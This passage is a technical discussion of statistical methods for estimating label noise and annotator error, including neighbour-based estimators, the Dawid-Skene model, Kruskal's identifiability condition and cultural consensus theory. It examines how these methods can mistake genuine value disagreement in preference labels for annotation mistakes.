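Zhu and colleagues count how often each pattern of agreement between neighbors' labels occurs across the whole dataset, and infer the error rates from those frequencies. This differs from a majority vote among neighbors, which would change a comment's label from "acceptable" to "abusive" if both of its neighbors were labeled "abusive", and would be wrong whenever the neighbors had the bad labels.

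For two classes, let m₁ be the frequency with which a label is positive, m₂ the frequency with which two given labels in a group of three are both positive, and m₃ the frequency with which all three are. Then

m₁ = p·h + (1 − p)·f
m₂ = p·h² + (1 − p)·f²
m₃ = p·h³ + (1 − p)·f³.

If 60% of items are truly positive and the positive rates are 0.9 and 0.2, the three frequencies are 0.62, 0.502 and 0.4406. To go backwards, write s for the sum h + f and r for the product h·f. Both h and f solve the equation t² = s·t − r. Substituting this into the second and third lines gives m₂ = s·m₁ − r and m₃ = s·m₂ − r·m₁. Eliminating r leaves

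s = (m₃ − m₁·m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.12936 / 0.1176 = 1.1,

and then r = 1.1 × 0.62 − 0.502 = 0.18. The two numbers with sum 1.1 and product 0.18 are 0.9 and 0.2. The share of truly positive items follows as (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6.

The denominator m₂ − m₁² equals p(1 − p)(h − f)². If all items have the same true label or the labels carry no information, it is zero and the equations have no unique solution. The equations also don't determine which rate belongs to which class. Swapping the rates and setting the share of truly positive items to 40% gives the same frequencies. Zhu and colleagues rule out this swap by assuming that the correct label is always the most likely one. With that assumption and an invertible matrix, they prove that the solution is unique for any number of classes.

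The equations recover only the share of positive labels in each of two groups of items, 90% in one and 20% in the other. These frequencies would be the same if the 10% who dissent in the first group did so from conviction and different annotators labeled the neighboring items. Interpreting 0.9 and 0.2 as error rates requires assuming that each item has a single true label.

#### How often neighbors share a true label

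Zhu and colleagues checked the neighbor condition on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. It held for 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images when the representations came from a network trained on correct labels, but a developer with correct labels would not need the method. The condition held less often when the networks were trained on noisy labels.

| Labels used to train the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
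|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 20% wrong | 88–89% | 83–84% |
| 40% wrong | 78–80% | 65–68% |

When neighbors have different true labels, the equations count the difference as noise. Suppose annotators make no mistakes and half the items are truly positive, but in 20% of the groups one item's true label differs from that of the other two. Then m₁ = 0.5, m₂ = 0.433 and m₃ = 0.4, and the equations give positive rates of 0.93 and 0.07. A developer would conclude that 7% of the labels are wrong when none are. If 35% of the groups are mixed, the figure rises to 13%.

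Moral questions are likely to produce mixed groups, because a single detail can change the answer. Suppose a second user sends almost the same message but adds that her grandmother, before falling ill, made the family promise never to lie to her. Many annotators who preferred the soothing answer in the first case would now prefer the truth. Because the two prompts share nearly all their words, they would probably be close neighbors, and the votes for honesty on the second would look like mistaken votes on the first.

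The method did fairly well on photographs labeled by people. Zhu and colleagues paid workers to label each image in the CIFAR-10 training set once. The estimated matrix had an error of 0.097, or roughly five percentage points of misplaced probability for each class. They also estimated 300 local matrices, each from an image and its 250 nearest neighbors, with an average error of 0.110. The local version allows noise to vary across the dataset but assumes constant error rates within each neighborhood.

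A classifier trained with the estimated matrix reached 90.62% accuracy, compared with 83.50% for ordinary training. However, co-teaching, in which two networks select probably correct labels for each other, reached 90.39% without estimating a matrix. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an estimated matrix is right.

#### From photographs to text

Most value questions come as text, where neighbors are less reliable. A representation of a sentence also encodes words such as "the" and "is", which can make two texts look close for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Beyond Images*, Zhu and colleagues tested several estimators on text, using representations from BERT, an early language model. They added class-dependent noise themselves, so they knew the matrix they were trying to recover. One dataset, Jigsaw, contained about 160,000 online comments labeled toxic or not.

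| Average error rate added to the Jigsaw labels | Anchor-based method | Neighbor method | Neighbor method with reweighted features | Guessing 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last four columns give the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities. In the first row, the neighbor method was off by 14 points when the error rate was only 11%. A developer who relied on it could have believed the labels were twice as noisy as they were.

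Oddly, the estimates were better when there was more noise. For Yelp reviews with one to five stars, where all the methods did badly, with errors of 0.37 or more at low noise, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already noisy. If 20% of them were wrong, adding 10% noise would produce a total of 26%, and an accurate estimator would seem to be off by 16 points. Adding 40% would produce 44%, a gap of only 4 points. Another possible reason for the errors is that two customers can describe the same dinner in similar words but give it different stars because they have different standards. The estimator would count that difference as noise too.

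The reweighting in the table separates the representation into uncorrelated parts, then gives less weight to those that reveal little about the observed labels. This helps when the uninformative parts encode filler words, but it is risky when a detail matters to only a few annotators. The promise never to lie might affect few labels in a large file, so the part that encodes it could get a low weight, and the two prompts about grandmothers would move closer together. Newer language models presumably produce better representations than BERT, but better representations don't determine which details should count as morally relevant.

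### Other routes to noise that varies by item

Several methods are designed to recover T(x) without assuming that all items share one matrix. Liu and colleagues show that an item's features can replace the extra labels. The features must be disentangled, meaning independent of each other once we know the true label, and each must carry some information about that label. With K classes, one label per item and K such features identify the matrix shared by a group of items, if the developer knows which items belong to the group. With two classes, for example, the item's label and two features give three independent clues to the true label.

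If the groups are unknown, we need 2|G|K − 1 features, where |G| is the number of groups, so two classes and five hidden groups would need 19. If the groups are known, a number that grows only with the logarithm of K is enough, provided we accept exceptions with probability zero. Merging groups with different error rates introduces error. For example, if annotators err 10% of the time on easy items and 30% on hard ones, the distances from any single matrix to the two true ones add up to at least 0.28.

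Liu and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise in 40% of the labels. With features learned from the noisy labels, the neighbor method was off by an average of 8.4 percentage points per matrix entry. The error fell to 2.9 points with SimCLR, which learns features from the images alone, and to 2.5 with IPIRM, which is designed to disentangle features more fully.

The theorem identifies whatever hidden variable makes the features independent. That variable is plausibly the kind of object in photographs of animals and vehicles, but in prompts about family dilemmas it could just as well be the topic or the writer's mood. A developer would then have no reason to treat it as showing which answer is better.

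Berthon and colleagues instead add a confidence score for each label, the probability that the label is correct, which the 70% example lacks. With the error rates given earlier, a vote for B has a score of 0 if A is certainly right, but 0.77 if A is right for only 70% of such items. Their method also needs a set of anchor points, and it assumes that when an annotator errs, the choice among the wrong labels doesn't depend on the item. That assumption always holds when there is only one wrong label.

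The scores are hard to obtain. Berthon and colleagues propose using a neural network's output probabilities. But a network trained on the observed labels estimates how likely people are to choose B, so it would give B about 0.3 under both explanations.

Annotators could report their own confidence, but a person who dissents on principle may be very sure. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A for the dementia item, 30% choose B, and all are 95% confident. The implied probability that A is the true label is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and the implied error rate is only 5%. The minority's votes still count, but the model treats a disagreement between people as a mixture of items, some with true label A and some with B.

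Another approach is to assume that T(x) changes smoothly. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, reason that people tend to confuse similar-looking images in similar ways. They penalize an estimate in proportion to the squared difference between the matrices of neighboring items. Smoothness alone can't determine T(x) uniquely, even with infinite data, although they expect it to. In the 70% example, each explanation applies a single matrix to all the items, so neither incurs a penalty. The method also depends on first extracting examples whose labels are very probably correct.

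Causal structure can help when the true label produces the item. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographed house numbers. The number comes first, someone makes a plate from it, and a camera records the plate. The images therefore form clusters that reflect the true numbers, even before anyone labels them. Yao and colleagues fit a model of this process and argue that it "encourages" identifiability, which is a weaker claim than a proof. Clustering doesn't show which digit each cluster represents, so the method again needs reliable examples to match each cluster to a digit.

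In a comparison of two answers, the user usually writes the prompt and the chatbot writes the answers before anyone judges which is better, so the judgment has not shaped the text. A developer could instead set the labels first by asking writers for one honest answer and one comforting answer to each prompt. The text would then show which answer is the honest one, but not whether honesty is better.

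In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) let the item influence the true label. They divide each item into a part that determines the true label and a part that is sensitive to noise, such as a smudge that makes a 5 look like a 6. They prove that a causal version of the transition matrix is identifiable if a developer can recover the noise-sensitive part. The formula still contains the true label, which nobody observes, so they use confident examples in its place. In the dementia item, someone would also have to decide whether the husband's death four years ago belongs to the part that determines the right answer or the part that misleads people.

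The smooth and causal methods therefore all rely on examples that seem reliably labeled, and they select those examples using the same noisy labels. Berthon and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using an artificial dataset of three concentric rings in which errors are more common toward the top. They trained a network on only the examples it fitted best, a common way of finding reliable labels. After ten rounds, most of the selected examples came from the clean region at the bottom, and few came from the top. In preference data, the underrepresented examples would include the contested items, so the developer would be estimating error rates for those items from items on which people agree.

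## Several annotators, each asked once

A developer who does not want to take error rates from other items can ask several people to label the same item. If the item has a true label, it is the same for every annotator, so the developer does not have to assume anything about neighboring items. How often the annotators agree then gives information about their errors that a single label cannot.

### The Dawid-Skene model

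The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In their model, each item has one true label, and each annotator has a personal transition matrix that applies to every item. Ana may miss more abusive comments than Ben, but the model assumes she is as likely to miss an open threat as a veiled one. It also assumes that annotators err independently, given the true label. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes many later methods that keep one matrix per annotator, some of which fit the matrices and a classifier jointly.

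With M annotators, the probability that an item receives the labels l₁ to l_M is

P(l₁, …, l_M) = Σₖ πₖ · T¹(k, l₁) · … · Tᴹ(k, l_M),

where πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and Tᵐ(k, l) is the probability that annotator m gives label l when the true label is k.

A developer who knew the true labels could count each annotator's errors, and one who knew the error rates could work out the probable true labels. Since the developer knows neither, the EM algorithm (short for expectation-maximization) alternates between them:

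1. Start with a guess at the true labels, usually the vote shares. A comment that two of three annotators marked as abusive counts as two-thirds abusive.
2. Estimate each annotator's matrix, and the share of each true label, from that guess.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 puts Ana's accuracy at 95% on both kinds of comment and Ben's and Cleo's at 70%, and half of all comments are abusive. Ana marks one comment as acceptable, while Ben and Cleo mark it as abusive. These three labels have probability 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if the comment is abusive, and 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if it is acceptable. The probability that the comment is abusive is therefore 0.0245 / (0.0245 + 0.0855), or 0.22, so Ana's label outweighs the other two. In the next tally of errors, the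 comment counts as 0.22 of an abusive comment, down from 0.67 at the start, which lowers Ben's and Cleo's estimated accuracy a little.

Each round either raises the probability of the recorded labels or leaves it unchanged. The loop can still settle on a solution that is not the best one, so the starting guess matters. It also returns one set of matrices even when others would fit equally well. Whether a single set fits best depends on how many labels each item has and how informative each label is.

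### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal found a general condition for uniqueness in the 1970s. In the form Liu and colleagues use, a hidden variable takes one of K values, each with non-zero probability, and we observe p other variables that are independent given the hidden one. Here, the hidden variable is the true label and the observed variables are the annotators' answers. Each answer has a matrix with K rows, one for each true label.

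The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a combination of the others. The ordinary rank requires only that some set of that size be independent. Suppose an annotator sorts comments into threats, insults and harmless remarks, but treats threats and insults exactly alike:

| True label | "Threat" | "Insult" | "Harmless" |
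|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary rank is 2, but the Kruskal rank is 1 because two of the rows are equal. Kruskal's condition for identifying all the matrices and the shares of the true labels is

Kr(M₁) + … + Kr(M_p) ≥ 2K + p − 1,

where Kr stands for the Kruskal rank. With three classes, p annotators like this one contribute p to a sum that has to reach p + 5, so adding more of them never helps. That is as it should be, since none of them distinguishes a threat from an insult.

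*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) notes that a matrix of full row rank also has full Kruskal rank. The paper applies Kruskal's condition to labelers that may only narrow down the possible answers. Its proof divides the labelers into three groups and treats each group's combined output as a single observation, so a group can distinguish classes that no member distinguishes alone. Two groups with Kruskal rank K and one with Kruskal rank 2 add up to 2K + 2, exactly the total required for three observations.

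Neither Kruskal's condition nor the neighbor method determines which name belongs to which hidden class (the permutation of the classes). This hardly matters for photographs, because anyone can look at a few and see which class contains the dogs.

### Three labels for each item

Liu and colleagues apply Kruskal's condition to a single item x. They assume that all annotators share the matrix T(x), which can differ from item to item. They call a label informative if T(x) has full rank. With two classes, this means only that the hit rate h differs from the false-alarm rate f. They prove that three informative labels, independent given the true label, are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x).

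Three labels are sufficient because each of the three matrices has Kruskal rank K, and 3K is at least 2K + 2 whenever there are two or more classes. With two labels, the ranks sum to 2K, one short of the required 2K + 1. Kruskal's condition is only sufficient, so falling short of it doesn't prove that two labels are too few. Liu and colleagues use a counterexample to show that three are necessary.

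Their counterexample has two classes and two labels per item. A developer can observe m₁, the frequency of a positive label, and m₂, the frequency with which both labels are positive. The frequency with which both are negative adds no information, because it equals 1 − 2m₁ + m₂. The three unknowns p, h and f cannot be determined from m₁ and m₂ alone. The table gives the paper's two solutions and adds m₃, the frequency of three positive labels.

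| p | h | f | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.361 |
| 0.8 | 0.758 | 0.07 | 0.620 | 0.461 | 0.348 |

Apart from rounding, the two solutions predict the same results for pairs of labels. In one, 20% of the labels are wrong, and in the other nearly 21% are, but the errors are split differently between the two classes. A third label can distinguish the solutions, but a developer would need about 6,000 triples of labels before the gap in m₃ reached twice its sampling error.

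An item with three labels supplies only one triple. The theorem concerns the whole distribution of triples for a given x, so in practice a developer still pools items that look alike. Unlike in the neighbor method, the pooled items can have different true labels, because the three labels in each triple come from the same item and therefore share a true label.

Independence is harder to guarantee. Suppose three annotators paste every item into the same chatbot and copy its answer. Their labels always agree, so m₁, m₂ and m₃ are equal, and the agreement equations from the neighbor method give h = 1 and f = 0. A developer would conclude that none of the labels is wrong, however often the chatbot errs. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that artificial labels added from several trained networks are likely to depend on each other because the networks are alike.

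### Why another theorem asks for more

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, treat the labels of an item as draws from a mixture of C distributions, one for each class. They use an older theorem on such mixtures to show that the mixture is identifiable if and only if each item has at least 2C − 1 labels. Two classes therefore require three labels per item, three classes require five, and ten require 19. WebVision, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, would need 1,998 more labels for every image.

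The two theorems agree for two classes because a matrix with two different rows of probabilities always has full rank. Each row sums to 1, so one can be a multiple of the other only if they are equal.

With three classes the rows can all differ and still be dependent. Suppose annotators seldom use the label "insult" and divide the real insults between the other two labels:

| True label | "Threat" | "Insult" | "Harmless" |
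|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insult | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, so the matrix lacks full rank and the three-label theorem does not apply. Any two rows are independent, so the Kruskal rank is 2. Kruskal's condition becomes 2p ≥ 6 + p − 1, or p ≥ 5, and for C classes it becomes p ≥ 2C − 1. Liu and colleagues' figure of three labels therefore holds when the matrix has full rank, while Nguyen, Do and Carneiro's figure of 2C − 1 also covers the worst case, in which the rows merely differ.

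Nguyen, Do and Carneiro object that full rank becomes harder to ensure as the number of classes grows, and that nobody has explained what it requires of an annotator. The objection is fair for WebVision but doesn't apply to preference comparisons, where there are two classes and both theorems require three labels.

Collecting 1,998 extra labels per image would cost too much, so they generate the labels instead. They mix an item's own label distribution with those of its nearest neighbors, weighted by similarity, draw as many labels as the theorem requires, and run the EM algorithm on the result. This approach was competitive with leading methods on several image benchmarks. But the generated labels contain no new human judgments, so the method depends on similar items having similar labels. Drawing 2C − 1 labels does not correct the errors that arise when they don't.

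### Items that break an annotator's usual pattern

The Dawid-Skene model lets error rates vary between annotators but not between items, and the three-label theorem does the reverse. *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) allows some variation of both kinds. Each annotator has a confusion matrix that holds for most items, and a minority of items, the outliers, depart from it.

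One annotator is not enough to find the outliers, because a flexible neural network can reproduce all of that person's label probabilities without treating any item as an outlier.

Several annotators can reveal outliers because their probabilities of marking a comment as abusive normally rise and fall together. Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on abusive and non-abusive comments alike. If a comment has probability p of being abusive, they mark it as abusive with probabilities 0.1 + 0.8p, 0.2 + 0.6p and 0.3 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 1, these trace a straight line from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). A comment at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) is far from the line, because the third probability should be near 0.7. With only the first annotator, the line is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, and nearly any comment lies on it.

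Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu prove that, with enough data, their method identifies the outliers exactly and estimates the matrices and the classifier accurately. The proof requires that at most half of the items are outliers and that the outliers lie off the line. An item so hard that all three annotators guess would sit at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is on the line at p = 0.5, so the method would miss it. One version of the theorem also requires each class to have a near-anchor and a specialist, an annotator who gives that class's label almost always when it is correct and almost never when it is not. Another version replaces both requirements with the "sufficiently scattered" condition, which for two classes again amounts to having anchors.

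The method did well on photographs labeled by people. On the CIFAR-10 images that Wei and colleagues had relabeled three times, it reached 92.1% accuracy, against 90.1% for the best rival. On 2,514 images in 15 classes, labeled by 100 online workers with an average error rate of 43%, it reached 93.7% against 81.1%. On a third dataset, LabelMe, it led by only 0.4 points. Images with high outlier scores tended to be blurred or have distracting backgrounds.

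A moral objection could produce the same pattern as a blurred photograph. If the third annotator agrees with the others on most comparisons but rejects any answer that deceives a patient, the dementia item will lie far from the line. The method would correctly flag the item as unusual and then limit its influence on the classifier, just as it would if the annotator had misread the item.

### One true label for everyone

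All these models assume that an item has a single true label, the same for every annotator. For the dementia item, that assumption is in dispute. Two accounts could explain its 70/30 split. In the shared-error account, A is right and every annotator has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. In the two-camps account, 70% of people think A is better, 30% think B is better, and nobody makes a mistake.

If we draw annotators at random from a large pool and ask each of them once, each annotator independently says A with probability 0.7 in the shared-error account, and independently belongs to the A camp with probability 0.7 in the two-camps account. Under both accounts, the probability of any particular sequence of n votes with k for A is therefore 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The table compares these accounts with the earlier explanation that A is right for 70% of the items that look like this one, with h = 0.9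 and f = 0.233.

| Account | One label is A | Two labels are both A | Three labels are all A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.343 |
| Two camps | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.343 |
| A is right for 70% of similar items | 0.70 | 0.583 | 0.514 |

Collecting several labels per item can show whether the 70% came from a blend of items with different true labels. If it did, annotators would agree with each other more often than chance, and two labels per item are enough to detect this. Many labels per item also show how vote shares are distributed across items, which one label per item cannot. But for a single item, even unlimited annotators would reveal only the 70% vote share, which both accounts imply.

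The agreement equations fail here for the same reason. They divide by the covariance m₂ − m₁², which measures how much one annotator's label helps predict another's. On the dementia item, the covariance is 0.49 − 0.7² = 0. The numerator, m₃ − m₁m₂, is 0.343 − 0.343, also zero, so the equations give 0/0. The three-label theorem doesn't cover this case, because Kruskal's condition requires every true label to have non-zero probability, and in the shared-error account B has zero probability. In the two-camps account, the annotators have no hidden label in common, so there is none to infer from their answers.

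Pooling the dementia item with others that have different vote shares would make the covariance positive and give the equations a solution. But as with the neighbor method, the resulting rates are error rates only if each item has a single true label.

### What anonymous forced choices leave open

The two accounts are extremes, and people may also have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which combinations fit a given vote share when the labels are anonymous and each annotator must choose A or B. Score a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and an abstention as 0. Each annotator has a stable type z, with two properties on a given item. One is a(z), the probability that the annotator would abstain if the form allowed it. The other is m(z), the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three numbers then describe the pool:

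- μ, the average of m(z), is the overall lean toward A.
- τ, the variance of m(z) between annotators, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a(z), is the share of abstentions that the forced choice hides.

People without a preference are assumed to be equally likely to choose A or B. If a vote for A is labeled +1 and a vote for B is labeled −1, the vote share for A is (1 + μ)/2, where μ is the mean label. A 70% share therefore means μ = 0.4. The total variance of the labels is 1 − μ² = 0.84, and τ is the part of this variance that comes from stable differences between people.

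Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The pairs of α and τ that fit a given μ are exactly those, from zero upward, with

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limit on α holds because coin tosses cancel out, so a lead of 0.4 requires at least 40% of the answers to express a real preference. The limit on τ holds because |m(z)| can't exceed 1 − a(z), and squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size. The average of m(z)² is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance. For the 70/30 item, α can be anything up to 0.6 and τ anything up to 0.84 − α.

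| Pool of annotators, all giving 70% for A | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 on each occasion | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 0 | 0.84 |
| 60% always choose A, 20% always choose B, 20% have no preference | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 40% always choose A and 60% have no preference | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on the rest | 0.6 | 0 |

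Every point between these is also possible, as Saravanan and colleagues prove by mixing pools. Two pools with the same μ and α can be combined in any proportion, and the combined pool's τ is the average of their τ values, weighted by that proportion. For example, a pool drawn half from the first row and half from the second has τ = 0.42 and still gives 70% for A.

An even split (μ = 0) is consistent with the widest range of explanations, including three that call for different actions: everyone may be undecided from one day to the next (τ = 0, α = 0), half may always choose A and half always B (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody may have any preference (τ = 0, α = 1).

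No statistical test on the labels can distinguish a world of undecided people from a world with two groups, because the labels have the same distribution in both. If a test declares "two groups" with probability q, it is wrong with probability q when people are undecided and 1 − q when there are two groups. Lowering the false alarms to 5% therefore means missing 95% of the real divisions, however many labels there are. The same argument covers any rule for choosing an action, and any number of items. In simulations with matched vote shares and 512 anonymous labels per item, a rule that used only those labels performed about as well as guessing among the three actions.

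A forced choice would hide even more if annotators with no preference leaned toward one answer instead of flipping a fair coin. Suppose 60% of annotators have no preference and choose A because it is listed first, while 10% prefer A and 30% prefer B. A again gets 70% of the vote, although annotators with a preference favor B by three to one. Showing the answers in random order would remove this bias, but not a habit of choosing the longer answer.

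Even knowing τ would not show whether the stable differences are differences in values. Of the 30 dissenters described earlier, six wrongly expect the grandmother to remember, and they would add to τ just as the 15 principled ones do. Researchers can measure τ by repeating questions and α by letting annotators abstain, but they can measure neither from anonymous forced choices.

### Seven annotators against three

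The Dawid-Skene model requires a record of who gave each label. Even with that record, it can treat a minority's value disagreement as labeling error, because it allows only one true label per item.

Suppose ten annotators judge pairs of answers, one comforting and one honest. The comforting answer is labeled A in half of the pairs and B in the rest. Seven annotators prefer the comforting answer and three prefer the honest one, but each chooses the other answer by mistake on 5% of the pairs. If the EM algorithm starts from the vote shares, it soon treats the comforting answer as the true label for almost every pair. It then estimates that the seven are 95% accurate and the three are 5% accurate.

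The model treats a vote from an annotator with 5% accuracy as strong evidence for the opposite answer. A vote from one of the seven multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A vote for honesty from one of the three multiplies the odds of the *comforting* answer by the same factor, so their view would have fared better if they had not voted.

The same labels fit equally well if the honest answer is always the true one, with the three annotators 95% accurate and the seven 5% accurate. Kruskal's condition leaves this permutation of the classes undetermined. A developer chooses between the two fits by starting from the majority vote, or by assuming that most annotators are better than chance. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu suggest inspecting a few anchor items to determine which class is which, but a file containing only dilemmas has no anchors. The labels show two opposed camps,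 but which camp is treated as bad annotators depends on the developer's assumption.

Annotators rarely oppose the others on every item. More realistically, the three might agree with the others on 60 items out of 100 and choose honesty on the remaining 40. The model then estimates their accuracy at about 60%, so each of their votes multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the seven are still 95% accurate, a seven-to-three vote for A on the dementia item gives odds of 19⁷/1.5³, or about 265 million to one, in favor of A. The three also lose influence on the 60 items where they agreed with the others, and a project that drops annotators below 70% accuracy would remove them.

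A richer noise model can make matters worse. Li, Xia and colleagues let the matrix vary with both the annotator and the item, which requires estimating at least 120,000 matrix entries for 10,000 comparisons with three labels each. To make this feasible, they assume that similar annotators share a noise pattern. They begin with items whose best label is nearly certain, train one network on everyone's labels, adapt its last layer to each annotator, and then pool information between annotators whose last layers are similar. Three people who favor honesty in the same situations would count as similar, so the method could learn precisely when they dissent and treat all their dissent as noise.

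The file contains a clue that the Dawid-Skene model is wrong here. If the three annotators erred independently, each on 40% of the items, all three would dissent together on about 6 items in 100, but they do so on 40. A developer can use this clue only with a model that allows an item to have more than one correct label.

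## Following each annotator across items

A developer who records who gave each label can see whether the people who dissent on one item also dissent on others. On both the dementia item and the earlier one about a friend's dull novel, for example, A is the comforting answer, B is the honest one, and 70% of annotators choose A.

| Labels on the two items | Independent errors | Stable bloc |
|---|---|---|
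| A and A | 49% | 70% |
| A and B | 21% | 0% |
| B and A | 21% | 0% |
| B and B | 9% | 30% |

In the first column, each annotator has a 30% chance of choosing B on each item, regardless of their choice on the other. In the second, a bloc of 30% of annotators chooses B on both items. Each item's vote share is the same in both cases, so no number of anonymous labels would distinguish them. If labels are linked by annotator, a small sample is enough. Among 50 annotators, we would expect four or five to choose B twice if errors are independent, and 15 if there is a bloc.

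Most annotator pools fall somewhere between pure value disagreement and pure labeling noise. Suppose a quarter of annotators favor the honest answer, B, the rest favor the comforting one, and everyone picks the other answer by mistake on 10% of items. Then 30% choose B on each of two items, and 21% choose it on both. The same figures arise if about 20% of annotators always choose B and everyone else chooses it on about 13% of items. A third item of the same kind distinguishes the two cases, because 18.3% of annotators would choose B all three times in the first case and 19.8% in the second.

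This is Kruskal's result with the roles reversed, so the hidden variable is now the annotator's type and the items are the observations. Labels on three items can therefore identify two types, provided that the types give a particular label at different rates on each item and that a person's labels are independent once we know their type. As before, the hidden classes are unnamed, but this doesn't matter here because nobody has to decide which type is correct.

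### What a correlation does and doesn't reveal

If we score A as +1 and B as −1, the covariance between the two items is 0 for independent errors, 0.84 for the bloc, and 0.48 for the pool with two camps and 10% mistakes. If momentary variation on one item is unrelated to momentary variation on the other, the covariance cannot exceed √(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the persistent disagreement on each item. A covariance of 0.48 therefore means at least one item has a τ of 0.48 or more.

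The covariance can be zero even when τ is not. If 30% of annotators have a firm conviction about the grandmother, 30% have one about the novel, and the two convictions are independent, the joint shares are 49, 21, 21 and 9%. Independent errors would produce the same shares, but here nobody has made a mistake. Other items about dementia might reveal the first conviction. But if a view is unrelated to anything else the annotator says, linking the labels will not distinguish it from error.

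A bloc can also consist of people making the same mistake. If 30% of annotators misread "better" as the fact-checker did, they will choose B on both items and produce the second column of the table. A passing mood can also link an annotator's labels. Someone angry about a lie in their own family may choose B twice in one afternoon. Spreading the items over several days would reduce the effect of moods, but not of the misreading.

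### Working out the answer key

Anthropologists have long faced a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without knowing the accepted answers or who knows them best. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares this to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. The standard method is cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) set out in *Culture as Consensus*. Like the Dawid-Skene model, it starts by assuming one correct answer per question, but it also checks whether people share an answer key.

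Each person i has a competence Dᵢ, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Otherwise the person guesses. With two possible answers, persons i and j give the same one with probability (1 + DᵢDⱼ)/2. If they match on a fraction m of the questions, then

DᵢDⱼ = 2m − 1.

Three people give three such equations, enough to find all three competences. Romney and colleagues gave students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. One student matched two others on 27 and 25 questions, and those two matched each other on 34, so the products of each pair's competences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first student's competence, 0.125. The competence is therefore 0.35, the same as that student's real score adjusted for guessing. The other two students come out at 0.99 and 0.71, although both really scored 0.80,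 so three people give only a rough estimate. Across all 41 students, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the real scores.

Weighting the students by competence recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that the last name of the star of *Spartacus* was Burton. Most students agreed with it, but the star was Kirk Douglas. In this theory, competence measures how closely a person's answers match other people's. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) make the same point in *Carefully Considering Culture*, where they added the answers of ten language models to those of people in the World Values Survey. On some topics the models scored higher on competence than the human respondents, which shows that their answers were more typical, not that they knew the culture better.

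#### The eigenvalue check

If everyone shares one answer key, a single number per person reproduces the whole table of products DᵢDⱼ. Eigenvalues measure how much of the table each successive pattern accounts for, so with one shared key the first eigenvalue should be several times the second. Everyone's value in the first pattern should also be positive. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

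Romney and colleagues also applied the check to beliefs about illness in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. The other 12 didn't form a coherent group by themselves. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

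A common rule is that a ratio above 3 between the first two eigenvalues indicates a single culture. This rule can miss a minority with different values. Suppose a minority agrees with the majority on 60 of 100 items and prefers honesty on the other 40, and everyone errs 5% of the time. With unlimited items of this kind, the ratio depends only on the size of the minority.

| Minority's share of annotators | First eigenvalue divided by second | Result under the rule |
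|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | More than one culture |
| 20% | 4.3 | One culture |
| 10% | 9.5 | One culture |

A fifth of the pool can thus dissent together on 40% of the items without failing the check. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) simulated a panel for each of 20 countries by having a language model play four personas who judged 310 scenarios. Every panel passed, with median ratios above 22 for both models tested, even though the personas split on about a tenth of the scenarios on average, and on a third in one panel.

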